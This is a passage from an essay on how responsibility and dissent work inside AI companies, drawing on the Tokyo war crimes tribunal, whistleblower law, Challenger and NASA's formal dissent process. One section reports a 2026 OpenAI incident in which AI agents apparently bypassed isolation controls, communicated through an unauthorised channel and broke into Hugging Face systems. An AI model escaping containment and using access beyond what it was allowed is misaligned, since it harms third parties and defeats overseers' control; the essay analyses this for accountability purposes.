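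She can guard against this by writing down, before the next dispute, what would make her resign. Saunders similarly recommends that anyone racing to build a dangerous technology set out the conditions under which they would stop and a plan for stopping. He cites the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would get the bomb, and left once it was clear that it would not. Saunders also lists signs that an insider can no longer uphold her own principles, including having information withheld from her, being cut off from power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. When these signs appear, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

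Chloe might write down that she will resign if managers again alter a safety warning and nobody reverses the change, or if a year passes without a reasoned answer to any of her written objections. She could give a copy to a friend outside the company, who would ask her about it on a fixed date. The conditions need to be specific. In 2018 several senior people at Google had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon deal, a signatory could argue that selling a model without forbidding that use was different from supporting it. A pledge to resign if Google signed a military contract without a binding ban on using its models in such weapons would have left much less to argue about.

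Circumstances change, and it would be foolish to resign over a condition that no longer makes sense. Chloe could revise it, provided she explains the change to her friend before the event. The method doesn't determine how much risk she should accept. But if she can't name anything that would make her leave, she probably isn't staying because of her influence, since she would stay even if she had none.

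### The minister who stayed in the cabinet

The Allied tribunal that tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo had to decide what a minister should have done if he could not stop his government's crimes. Its 1948 judgment, extracted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Tokyo War Crimes Trial*, held that the cabinet shared responsibility for protecting prisoners. A minister who knows that the authorities are abusing prisoners, cannot prevent it and chooses to remain in the cabinet "willingly assumes responsibility for any ill-treatment in the future". This applied even to a minister whose department had nothing to do with prisoners.

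The tribunal treated officials below the cabinet more leniently and did not hold them responsible merely for failing to resign. Those whose work included protecting prisoners were responsible only if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did nothing effective within their powers.

IMTFE's *Verdicts*, the tribunal's findings on each defendant, find two foreign ministers at fault for doing too little about reported abuses. Koki Hirota received reports of the massacre at Nanking, raised them with the War Ministry and accepted its assurances that the atrocities would stop, though reports kept arriving for at least a month. The tribunal found him criminally negligent for not insisting that the cabinet act. Mamoru Shigemitsu, who took office in 1943, received repeated protests about the treatment of prisoners and suspected that something was wrong. The judges held that he should have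 "pressed the matter, if necessary to the point of resigning". They reduced his sentence partly because the army controlled Japan and speaking out would have taken great resolution.

A third foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, had opposed the army before the attack on the Western powers but stayed in office and supported the war once it began. He said that resigning would have been cowardly. The tribunal rejected this plea because he did resign the following year, in a dispute over how to treat occupied countries. The same objection would apply to an AI executive who says that leaving over safety would be desertion but later leaves over a reorganisation.

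The judges disagreed about how far such responsibility should go. *Dissent at Tokyo* (Cohen, 2016) examines the dissent of the French judge, Henri Bernard, who objected to holding people liable because of the positions they held. Bernard argued that an omission makes someone responsible for a crime only if the prosecution proves that he could have prevented it. On that view, a minister who was powerless to prevent the abuse can't be guilty of it, whether he resigned or not. The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, would have acquitted both Hirota and Shigemitsu.

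The tribunal also applied its rules unevenly. Totani (2014), in *International Military Tribunals at Tokyo, 1946–1949*, points to Kenryo Sato, who headed the Army Ministry bureau that controlled prisoners' affairs and knew of many protests. The tribunal acquitted him of war crimes because he could not act against his chief's decision, even though its own rule held officials in his position responsible for doing what they could. Totani finds that such inconsistencies undermine several verdicts.

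Bernard's objection is strong as a point about criminal guilt, because it seems wrong to convict someone of abuse that he could neither order nor stop. But the tribunal was right that staying in a cabinet is an act, and that it can help keep a government in power. Resigning can also be a way to exercise power, as when the war minister, Shunroku Hata, brought down a cabinet by leaving it in 1940. A minister who says he was powerless should at least have considered whether the cabinet could survive his resignation.

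The ruling does not apply directly to Ana's vote. The ministers knew, or had good reason to suspect, that crimes were already happening, while Ana faced a disputed risk. Her position would be closer to theirs if the board learned that managers were routinely rewriting safety warnings and it refused to stop them. She would then belong to a body that was knowingly failing in its duty to protect people. She could justify staying by doing something she could not do from outside, such as forcing the board to discuss each altered warning. If there were nothing more of that kind she could do, the case for resigning would be strong.

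Chloe and Dev are more like the lower officials. Their duty is to use the powers their jobs give them, so it can change as those powers change. The tribunal cleared Akira Muto of responsibility for Nanking, where he was a subordinate staff officer and could not stop the killing, but convicted him over later atrocities in the Philippines, where he was chief of staff and could influence policy. If Chloe became head of research, she could no longer use the excuse that nobody asked for her opinion.

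### What the law protects

An objector who goes outside the company may have to rely on whistleblower law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

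The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Dev would qualify, and Ben probably would. Chloe might not, and Ana isn't an employee if she only sits on the board. The Act also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or refuses to do a task, so Ben could report the launch but might lose his job for declining to run it.

The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The possible incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Dev warned that criminals would use the model as a tool, so his report might fall outside this part of the Act. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous release may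 be legal.

European law covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects board members and former workers as well as current staff, so Ana and Elif, the engineer who resigned, could both use it. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. But it too requires a suspected breach of the law, and it is doubtful how much it would help an employee in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer.

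The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Federal law does let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Companies also cannot legally stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would help an employee whose company had lied to investors about safety. Neither rule clearly covers an employee who thinks her company is being reckless but has not lied or broken the law.

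Confidentiality agreements can discourage even protected reports. Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly to avoid causing problems for colleagues who stayed, but then he received a non-disparagement agreement. He writes that OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' vested shares, worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about the company, and that it kept the agreements secret from current employees. He points out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressured that person to stay silent. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement after it became public.

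A company can reasonably ask employees to protect its model designs and its customers' data, but not to hide a danger from the people it may harm. A promise someone makes under threat of losing pay she has already earned has little moral force, though breaking it may still be expensive. An employee thinking of leaving should therefore see a lawyer before she signs anything.

### What Elif still answers for

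Elif isn't responsible for how the company behaves after she leaves. The Tokyo tribunal similarly judged Togo on his conduct during his two periods as foreign minister, and did not hold him responsible for the abuse of prisoners in between, when he was out of office. But resigning did not clear him of what he had already done, and it does not clear Elif of whatever responsibility she has for the code she left behind.

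She is also responsible for how she left. If she told her manager only that she wanted a change, she gave up her influence without using it. Ben or Ana might have had something to take to the committee if she told them why she was leaving. Leaving quietly may be kinder to colleagues and safer for her, and it would be harsh to blame her much for it if she knew nothing that they didn't. Her silence is harder to excuse if she knew of a weakness in the safeguards that nobody else had noticed.

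Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice is less clear when an organisation's harm reaches everyone. A customer who stops buying bad bread no longer has to eat it, but Elif can't escape the model by leaving the company that made it, and the hospitals can't escape it either. If she learns after the first attack how the criminals got past the safeguards, she should tell the company at once. If it does nothing, she should tell the hospitals or the authorities enough to protect patients, without publishing instructions that other criminals could follow. She may have to get legal advice first, but that should take days, not months.

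An objector who keeps shares after leaving has a financial interest in the model's success. Selling them or giving them away would make her warnings more credible, but would not make up for withholding a warning. Once she has told what she knows to people who can act on it, and has answered an investigator's questions honestly, she has no special duty to spend the rest of her career campaigning against her former employer.

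## How does responsibility get lost among many contributors?

After questioning Elif, the engineer who resigned, an investigator still has to question the evaluators, managers, executives and directors who had a part in the release. Each may give an honest account and a plausible excuse. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. If he is right, even complete minutes might not establish who was morally responsible for the release.

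### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

Thompson rejects two easy answers. The first, blaming whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, because a chief executive can't control everything that thousands of employees do. Thompson (2017) adds in *Designing Responsibility* that this approach may also let a leader "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Such an announcement can end an inquiry before anyone finds out who softened the warning from Dev, the evaluator.

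The other easy answer is to blame the organisation and nobody in particular. Its members are then all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each did, so Ana, who voted against the release, is judged the same as the five who voted for it. Thompson accepts fining a company but objects to stopping there. He thinks it makes little practical difference whether a company is itself a moral agent, because people bear the penalties and carry out the reforms either way.

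He prefers to hold each person responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions were a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying this standard is mostly a matter of deciding which excuses to accept.

Thompson argues that the excuse "someone else would have done it" defeats itself. A person who uses it points to a substitute who would have been responsible instead, but that substitute could use the same excuse, and so on until nobody is responsible. An adviser who says that other people made the decision has a better excuse, but its strength depends on how much influence the adviser had.

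Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, ignorance of a subordinate's mistake doesn't excuse an executive if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she didn't foresee that one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. So the directors in the hospital case can't defend themselves by saying they never imagined anyone would edit Dev's warning. If managers earn bonuses for launching on time, a competent director should expect them to soften bad news before passing it up.

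Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean they disliked their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. The release committee may likewise have felt unable to hold a model back for a year while competitors went ahead, but it could have released the model to fewer users or delayed it by two weeks.

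Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Investigators may find nobody who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but they may find several people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the hospital case, it is much easier to establish who changed "would probably succeed" to "possible" than who caused the deaths.

Even so, Thompson concedes that the individuals' faults, taken together, often look small compared with the disaster. Pettit found the same shortfall in the ferry case.

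### From software to AI models

In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing and found many hands at four levels. Companies write software without any one person being responsible for every decision. Within a company, separate groups of engineers write separate parts. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. The fault may also lie in the hardware, or in how the hardware and software fit together. The most visible cause of an accident is therefore often far from where someone made the important decision.

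Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, updates her analysis of all four barriers for machine learning. In machine learning, some people choose the data and define the task. Others choose the type of model, train it many times with different settings and keep the version that scores best on a measure they chose. Still others monitor how it behaves after release. A harmful flaw can enter at any stage and get worse at a later one.

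Developers also build on models that other companies have trained, so a single component of a product may have many contributors. If that component causes harm in a use its maker didn't plan for, the maker can blame the developer for misusing it, and the developer can blame the maker for not stating its limits. Developers can also use the statistical nature of these systems as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94 per cent of the time. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected errors, and if accuracy later falls because of their own negligence, they may excuse that as a bug.

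Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm back through borrowed models is a solvable technical problem. That is plausible for finding the faulty component, but even a perfect log of every training run would not show why a manager rewrote a sentence or whether anyone had objected.

### Four ways to end up with nobody responsible

"Nobody was responsible" can describe quite different situations.

| How responsibility disappears | What a complete record would show |
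|---|---|
| No one contributed enough | Many small contributions, none of which seems to deserve much blame |
| No one knew enough | Several people who each had part of the evidence |
| No one had the power to stop it | People who saw the danger and could only advise |
| Outsiders can't find the facts | Who knew, who objected, who decided and who could have stopped it |

The problem is a lack of traceability, meaning records that show who did what, only when outsiders can't find the facts. Publishing every company email would solve only that problem. If the evidence really was scattered among twenty people, the emails would just show that each of them had a little of it. The remedy then is to change how the company shares information or who can halt a release.

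However, all four look the same from outside. A hospital's lawyer who learns only that "the company" released the model can't tell whether nobody was seriously at fault or the company is protecting someone who was. Traceability doesn't make anyone responsible, but it has a kind of priority because outsiders need it to tell which problem they have.

Whether such a gap matters depends on why one wants to assign responsibility, as the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and four colleagues pointed out in 2012, using climate change as their example. They define the problem of many hands as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility, and they distinguish responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what should happen next. If three managers each made a small, honest mistake, it may be right that none of them bears much blame for the deaths. But it would be unacceptable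 if nobody had the job of preventing the same thing at the next release.

Investigators may also have the facts and decline to judge anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, which stated that its aim was not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Its ten members came from two parties, and they may reasonably have feared that they would agree on nothing if they tried to assign blame. Thompson thinks the omission had serious drawbacks, because a report that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for people who face later decisions. But readers could at least use the published facts to judge for themselves.

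### What happened to Dev's warning

Suppose Dev reported a 70 per cent chance that attackers would succeed with the model's help, and the committee would have refused to release the model at any figure above 50 per cent. Three people handled the warning before the committee read it, and each had a reason for lowering the figure.

| Step | Chance of success stated | How responsibility starts to disappear |
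|---|---|---|
| Dev writes his report | 70% | It doesn't yet |
| A team leader summarises it and leaves out the most alarming test as unusual | 55% | The change is too small to matter alone |
| A department head softens the summary because many hospitals have newer software than Dev tested | 40% | The change is small, and she hasn't read the report |
| A launch manager fits twelve risks on a page and calls misuse "possible" | 25% | He doesn't know that anyone has already lowered the figure |
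| Dev reads the committee's papers an hour before the meeting | 25% | He knows what is wrong but can't correct the papers or postpone the vote |
| The company tells the hospitals that the committee "considered the risk of misuse" | None | The earlier versions exist, but only staff can read them |

Each of the three editors can truthfully say that the committee would have approved the release without his or her change, because the other two cuts of 15 points would still have brought the figure down to 40 per cent. A single cut would have left it at 55, so any two changes were enough to get the model released, but one was not. As with the three walkers lifting the tree, each change passes the NESS test, so an editor cannot deny being a cause by saying "I contributed too little". That may still be a fair argument for less blame, since leaving out one odd test result is a minor fault if the team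 leader honestly thought it misleading.

The launch manager didn't know that the figure had started at 70, but this excuses him less than it seems to. Anyone who has worked in a large company knows that summaries tend to leave out the most worrying parts, and he could have sent Dev the page and asked whether it was right. The five committee members had even less information, but they could have asked the same question.

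The committee had the power to stop the release but didn't know about the 70 per cent, while Dev knew and had no vote. Thompson notices the same split in badly designed organisations, where the people who see the defects may not be the ones with the authority to correct them.

The company's servers hold every version of the warning, with the name of whoever changed it and the time, so an employee with access could reconstruct the sequence in an afternoon. The hospitals can't do this because they don't have access. If the editors had agreed their changes by telephone and kept only the final page, even the company might be unable to find out what happened.

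### Assuming that another team has checked

Companies can lose track of responsibility even when no one softens a warning. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, described how this could happen in AI companies. Engineers may see their job as the quality of one product and expect managers or lawyers to deal with its wider effects. Managers may see their duty as producing revenue. The company may hire ethicists to think about the product's wider effects, but only as advisers with no real say in decisions.

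Interviews with people in such jobs give this some support. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in the technology industry, for 45 minutes to an hour each and looked for common themes in the transcripts. Product managers decide much of what goes into a product and when, and other staff often see them as the people who can stop a harmful product. The researchers also surveyed 303 people in several countries. About half called themselves product managers, and the rest had related jobs such as product design and marketing.

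Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, had done nothing about the responsible use of AI because they believed another team was handling it. One, whom the study calls Peter, mentioned the many teams and the bureaucracy between a product and the market, and said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team, and only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

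Smith and colleagues point out that if engineers think product managers decide ethical questions, and product managers think their own superiors do, it is unclear where the chain ends. A review with many stages can then be less safe than it looks. Suppose five teams approve a launch, and each has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw if it checks properly. If they all check and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the flaw gets through is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If four of them skip the check because they rely on the fifth, the chance is 1 in 5.

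The study is weak evidence about frontier AI companies. Google funded it, and a large technology company helped recruit interviewees, though the researchers promised the company would not see the data. Participants described their own behaviour, and many of those surveyed worked in fields such as retail and manufacturing, where they might only use a chatbot. The study also doesn't report how many of the 25 had assumed somebody else was checking. But it shows that the assumption occurs among people whose colleagues regard them as the ones in charge.

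Peter's excuse is mainly that he didn't know whether anyone had checked. It isn't a very good excuse, because he could have asked.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's staff had pieces of an important warning for weeks before anyone put them together. During internal training and security tests, the company's AI agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of Hugging Face's, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

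According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same channel. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders of that response did not know that the channel existed or understand what the communication meant. They closed some gaps and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face came within a week, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

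So at least two groups of employees had seen evidence of the problem before 5 July, but the people who most needed it did not have it. They lacked knowledge much more than power. The staff on call seem to have been able to stop the test, or at least to ask someone who could, but they judged it unnecessary. OpenAI has since admitted that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response. As the company says, this is easier to see in hindsight, and an odd message between two programs probably looked much less alarming in May.

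People chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards and to keep them running after the alert in June. It would still be easy to blame the computer, because OpenAI correctly describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, though the comparison fits less well with agents that plan their own steps. To its credit, OpenAI discusses its own failures as well as those of its models.

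Outsiders learned the facts slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack. A month later OpenAI published a detailed timeline, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that same week, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The dates already existed, so this part of the problem was one of traceability, and publication largely solved it.

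It is less clear who made the decisions. OpenAI's summary refers to "an internal team" and to the leaders of the response, and Axios to "on-call staff". There may be a good reason not to name a junior employee who misjudged one alert, but these descriptions also leave outsiders unable to tell whether anyone asked for the tests to stop. If nobody did, this case had no dissenting insiders, only people who had noticed something strange. If a manager overruled an employee who asked, the employee is as hard to identify as the manager.

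### Suing people without knowing their names

*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how this looks to a family. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued several OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, ten unnamed investors and ten unnamed employees, whom the complaint calls "John Doe Employees 1-10".

The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* describes these employees as current or former executives, officers, managers and engineers. It alleges that they took part in decisions to release GPT-4o in May 2024 after shortened safety testing, and that they overrode recommendations to delay the launch. It states that their true names are "presently unknown" and that the plaintiffs will add them later.

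These are unproven allegations. The number ten is a placeholder rather than an estimate, because California lawyers routinely list unnamed defendants in a complaint so they can add real people once they identify them. Still, the complaint shows how little the family could find out. They believed that some people inside the company had advised waiting and that others had overruled them, but they could name no one on either side except Altman.

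This hurts dissenters as well as the family. Anyone who did recommend a delay in 2024 belongs to the same anonymous staff of executives, managers and engineers as the people who allegedly overrode the recommendation. She can't get credit for her objection unless she comes forward, which may put her job at risk.

When outsiders can't see inside a company, they have little choice but to fall back on the easy answers that Thompson rejects. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a later wrongful-death suit, names Altman and several OpenAI entities as defendants, but no other individuals. Altman may well deserve to be a defendant, but outsiders can name him without seeing inside the company.

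A lawsuit can improve traceability, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, as Murati and Campbell did in the Musk trial. But the process is slow. More than 15 months after the Raines sued in San Francisco, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) described families there who were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. If a case settles early, the public may never see the documents.

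### How dissent can make the problem worse

Objections often make responsibility easier to find, since they show who saw the danger, but a vague record of them can obscure it. Suppose the minutes of the release committee read, "Members heard concerns about misuse and approved the release." The sentence is accurate, and everyone involved can use it to defend themselves. The five who voted yes can say they took the concerns into account. The managers can say they passed the warning on. Ana and the safety executive, Ben, can say they spoke up. But the sentence doesn't record what the concerns were or whether anybody had an answer to them.

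Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a subtle version of this failure, in which a company logs a genuine challenge only after it has made the decision. The record then shows that someone listened to the dissenter, but not that the dissent could have changed anything. Thomson saw something similar in the White House, where officials who had let George Ball speak against the war felt that they had been fair to his side. A company with a written record can also use it as evidence that it treated dissenters fairly.

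Colleagues may also worry less when they work with a known dissenter. If Ben always asks about safety, the others may stop asking and take his silence on some point as a sign that it is fine. They would be making the same mistake as Peter, except that they would be relying on one man instead of another team. Ben can't check everything, and he may have kept quiet about one risk only because he was busy arguing about another.

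Too many objections can hide the important ones. Suppose one release in twenty is dangerous and the safety staff object to every dangerous release. If they also object to nine in ten safe releases, an objection raises the chance that a release is dangerous only from 5 per cent to 5.5. If they object to just one in ten safe releases, it raises the chance to about 34 per cent. Staff who protect themselves by objecting to everything therefore make it easier for executives to ignore the warning that matters, and give them a better excuse for ignoring it.

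This is a reason for Ana to object to something specific and ask for a reply, not to keep quiet. She could have asked the committee how often the model had helped testers break into a hospital system, and had the minutes record her question and any answer. To answer, someone would have had to look up the number, and might have found Dev's report. If nobody had answered, an investigator could later have seen from the minutes what the committee failed to find out before it voted, and which member had asked.

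## How have other fields handled dissent and named responsibility?

A question in the minutes would help an investigator, but it could help the hospital patients only if it reached somebody who could stop the release. NASA, the US space agency, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have written procedures for taking an expert's objection to such a person. British banking regulators instead make each bank name in advance the executive who must answer for each part of the business.

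### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints stiffened in the cold.

The afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida could fall to 18°F (−8°C). One of them telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the site. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that he asked the engineers to recommend a launch temperature, and that he wanted engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision.

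They did so in a conference call with NASA that began at about 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might force them to wait until April.

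Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme, at first backed his engineers. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch.

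When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald expected to have to sign it as the company's senior man in Florida, but he said he wouldn't. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it late that night.

The engineers' evidence was not conclusive. Soot had got past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F as well as on one launched at 53°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger, though he thought the soot from the colder flight was much blacker and more extensive. It was therefore fair for NASA's managers to question the evidence, but they reversed the usual burden of proof. Boisjoly and McDonald both testified that contractors normally had to prove their hardware was ready to fly, and that on this call they had to prove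 it wasn't. Lund said he realised only days later that he had accepted the reversal.

Lund was in a similar position to Ben, the safety executive who also ran the launch. Lund was responsible for the engineering judgment and, as one of four managers, for what the company told an important customer. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

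### What Kilminster's signature made traceable

Kilminster (1986) signed *MTI Assessment of Temperature Concern on SRM-25 (51L) Launch*, which made it easy to establish who had spoken for Thiokol. His signature did not show that the engineers still objected, that four managers had settled the question among themselves, or that McDonald had refused to sign. The title at least showed that there had been a concern about temperature.

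People who read the fax took it to mean the matter was closed. William Lucas, Marshall's director, knew by 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had first advised against a launch below 53°F. He told the commission that he did not pass this on because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not be significant. Lucas was also outside the formal launch decision chain. So Kilminster's signature, which should have made him answerable, also gave Lucas a reason to stop asking questions.

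McDonald's refusal to sign left no separate record. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight-readiness documents. If that is right, nobody reading the fax would have noticed that McDonald's name was missing. McDonald was unsure of the normal procedure. He also rejected press reports that his supervisor had overruled him. He said, "I chose not to sign that," and explained that he thought the people with the data should make the recommendation.

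Besides withholding his name, he told Mulloy and Reinartz after the call that he would cancel the launch for three reasons: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and seas so rough that the booster recovery ships were heading for shore. He added that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him that these were not his problems, but that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

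Soon afterwards McDonald walked in on their telephone call to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. He heard them discuss the ships and the ice, and assumed they had already covered the O-rings while he was out waiting for the fax. They hadn't, and Mulloy later defended this by saying his level of management had resolved the issue. McDonald had good reason to trust a reporting system he knew well, and it would be harsh to blame him for not interrupting. Still, if he had, Aldrich could have heard the warning and acted on it.

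Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. That is easy to say after seven people have died, but the commission also thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

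The commission learned the full story from McDonald, not from the paperwork. At its first public hearing, a Marshall manager said that Thiokol had recommended the launch, which was true and matched the signed fax. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), McDonald was sitting at the back of a closed hearing four days later when Mulloy gave a similarly incomplete account. McDonald stood up for the engineers and told the commission that Thiokol had first recommended in writing against launching. Thiokol demoted him. Members of Congress then threatened to keep the company from ever winning another NASA contract if it punished the engineers, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the joints.

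The engineers disagreed about whether they had done enough. Boisjoly said in 1987 that he had no regrets, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, still regrets that he didn't say "There's a dissenting view here" before it ended. Boisjoly is right that they had already made their case to Marshall, but the managers there had not heard what happened while the line was muted. Hardy and Lucas both said that knowing how many engineers still objected would have changed their view. If so, telling them about the dissent might have mattered more than arguing further about soot.

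### NASA's formal dissent process

After the Challenger accident, NASA changed its launch procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But when the shuttle Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth in 2003, investigators partly blamed organisational barriers that blocked safety information and stifled differences of opinion.

The Columbia investigators recommended an engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA responded with what it calls Technical Authority. Engineers, safety specialists and medical officers now have a reporting line to the head of the agency, separate from the project managers' line, and funding that the projects don't control. People in this line also guide dissenters through the formal procedure.

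NASA's governance handbook (2020, last revised in December 2023) gives a team member three choices when her team makes a decision. She can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The second choice roughly matches the duty of fair play that Skerker assigns to an outvoted committee member. A Formal Dissent is for a decision that she thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review.

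1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record and through the formal process.
2. She and the people she disagrees with write down together which facts they agree on, and then each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
3. Both sides present their views together to the next level of management.
4. If she is dissatisfied with the outcome or the process, she can appeal to the level above, and eventually to the NASA Administrator.
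5. A manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to her and to the managers above.

The second and third steps would have helped in 1986. Lucas heard only from Marshall's managers that the engineers' concern had been resolved. A joint statement would have given him Boisjoly's view in words Boisjoly had approved. The same protection would have helped Dev, the evaluator whose warning three people softened in turn.

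The process also requires a dissent to rest on a clear and sound rationale, not on "vague or unyielding opposition". *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), describes such dissent as driven by data. This strict requirement filters out weak complaints, but the first people to feel uneasy may not have the data yet. Boisjoly had been trying since the previous October to get test results that would have strengthened his case. His photographs and flight records would probably have met the requirement, but a manager could have used the missing test results against him.

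None of these steps automatically suspends the decision during an appeal, though a director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing. An appeal that takes a week is useless the night before a launch. Hyde and colleagues are also wary of the opposite problem, "churn", in which people delay a project by threatening to file a dissent, or never file but keep disputing a risk that managers have accepted. They consider the second kind more common, which suggests that many engineers who disagree strongly still avoid the formal route, either because they expect nothing from it or because they fear the consequences. NASA forbids retribution, but a dissenter may still become unpopular with her team.

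### How the process fared with Starliner

In 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the International Space Station in Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft on its first crewed flight. Five of Starliner's thrusters had failed as it approached the station. NASA's formal route for dissent was by then well over a decade old, and a NASA decision memo, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), had listed improvements to it.

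The investigation report that NASA released in February 2026 drew on 66 interviews. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators found that strong personalities at NASA and Boeing discouraged dissent by presenting the data too optimistically. One interviewee compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Thiokol engineers had made the same complaint 38 years earlier. Another official, quoted by Roulette, said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", although NASA had published one.

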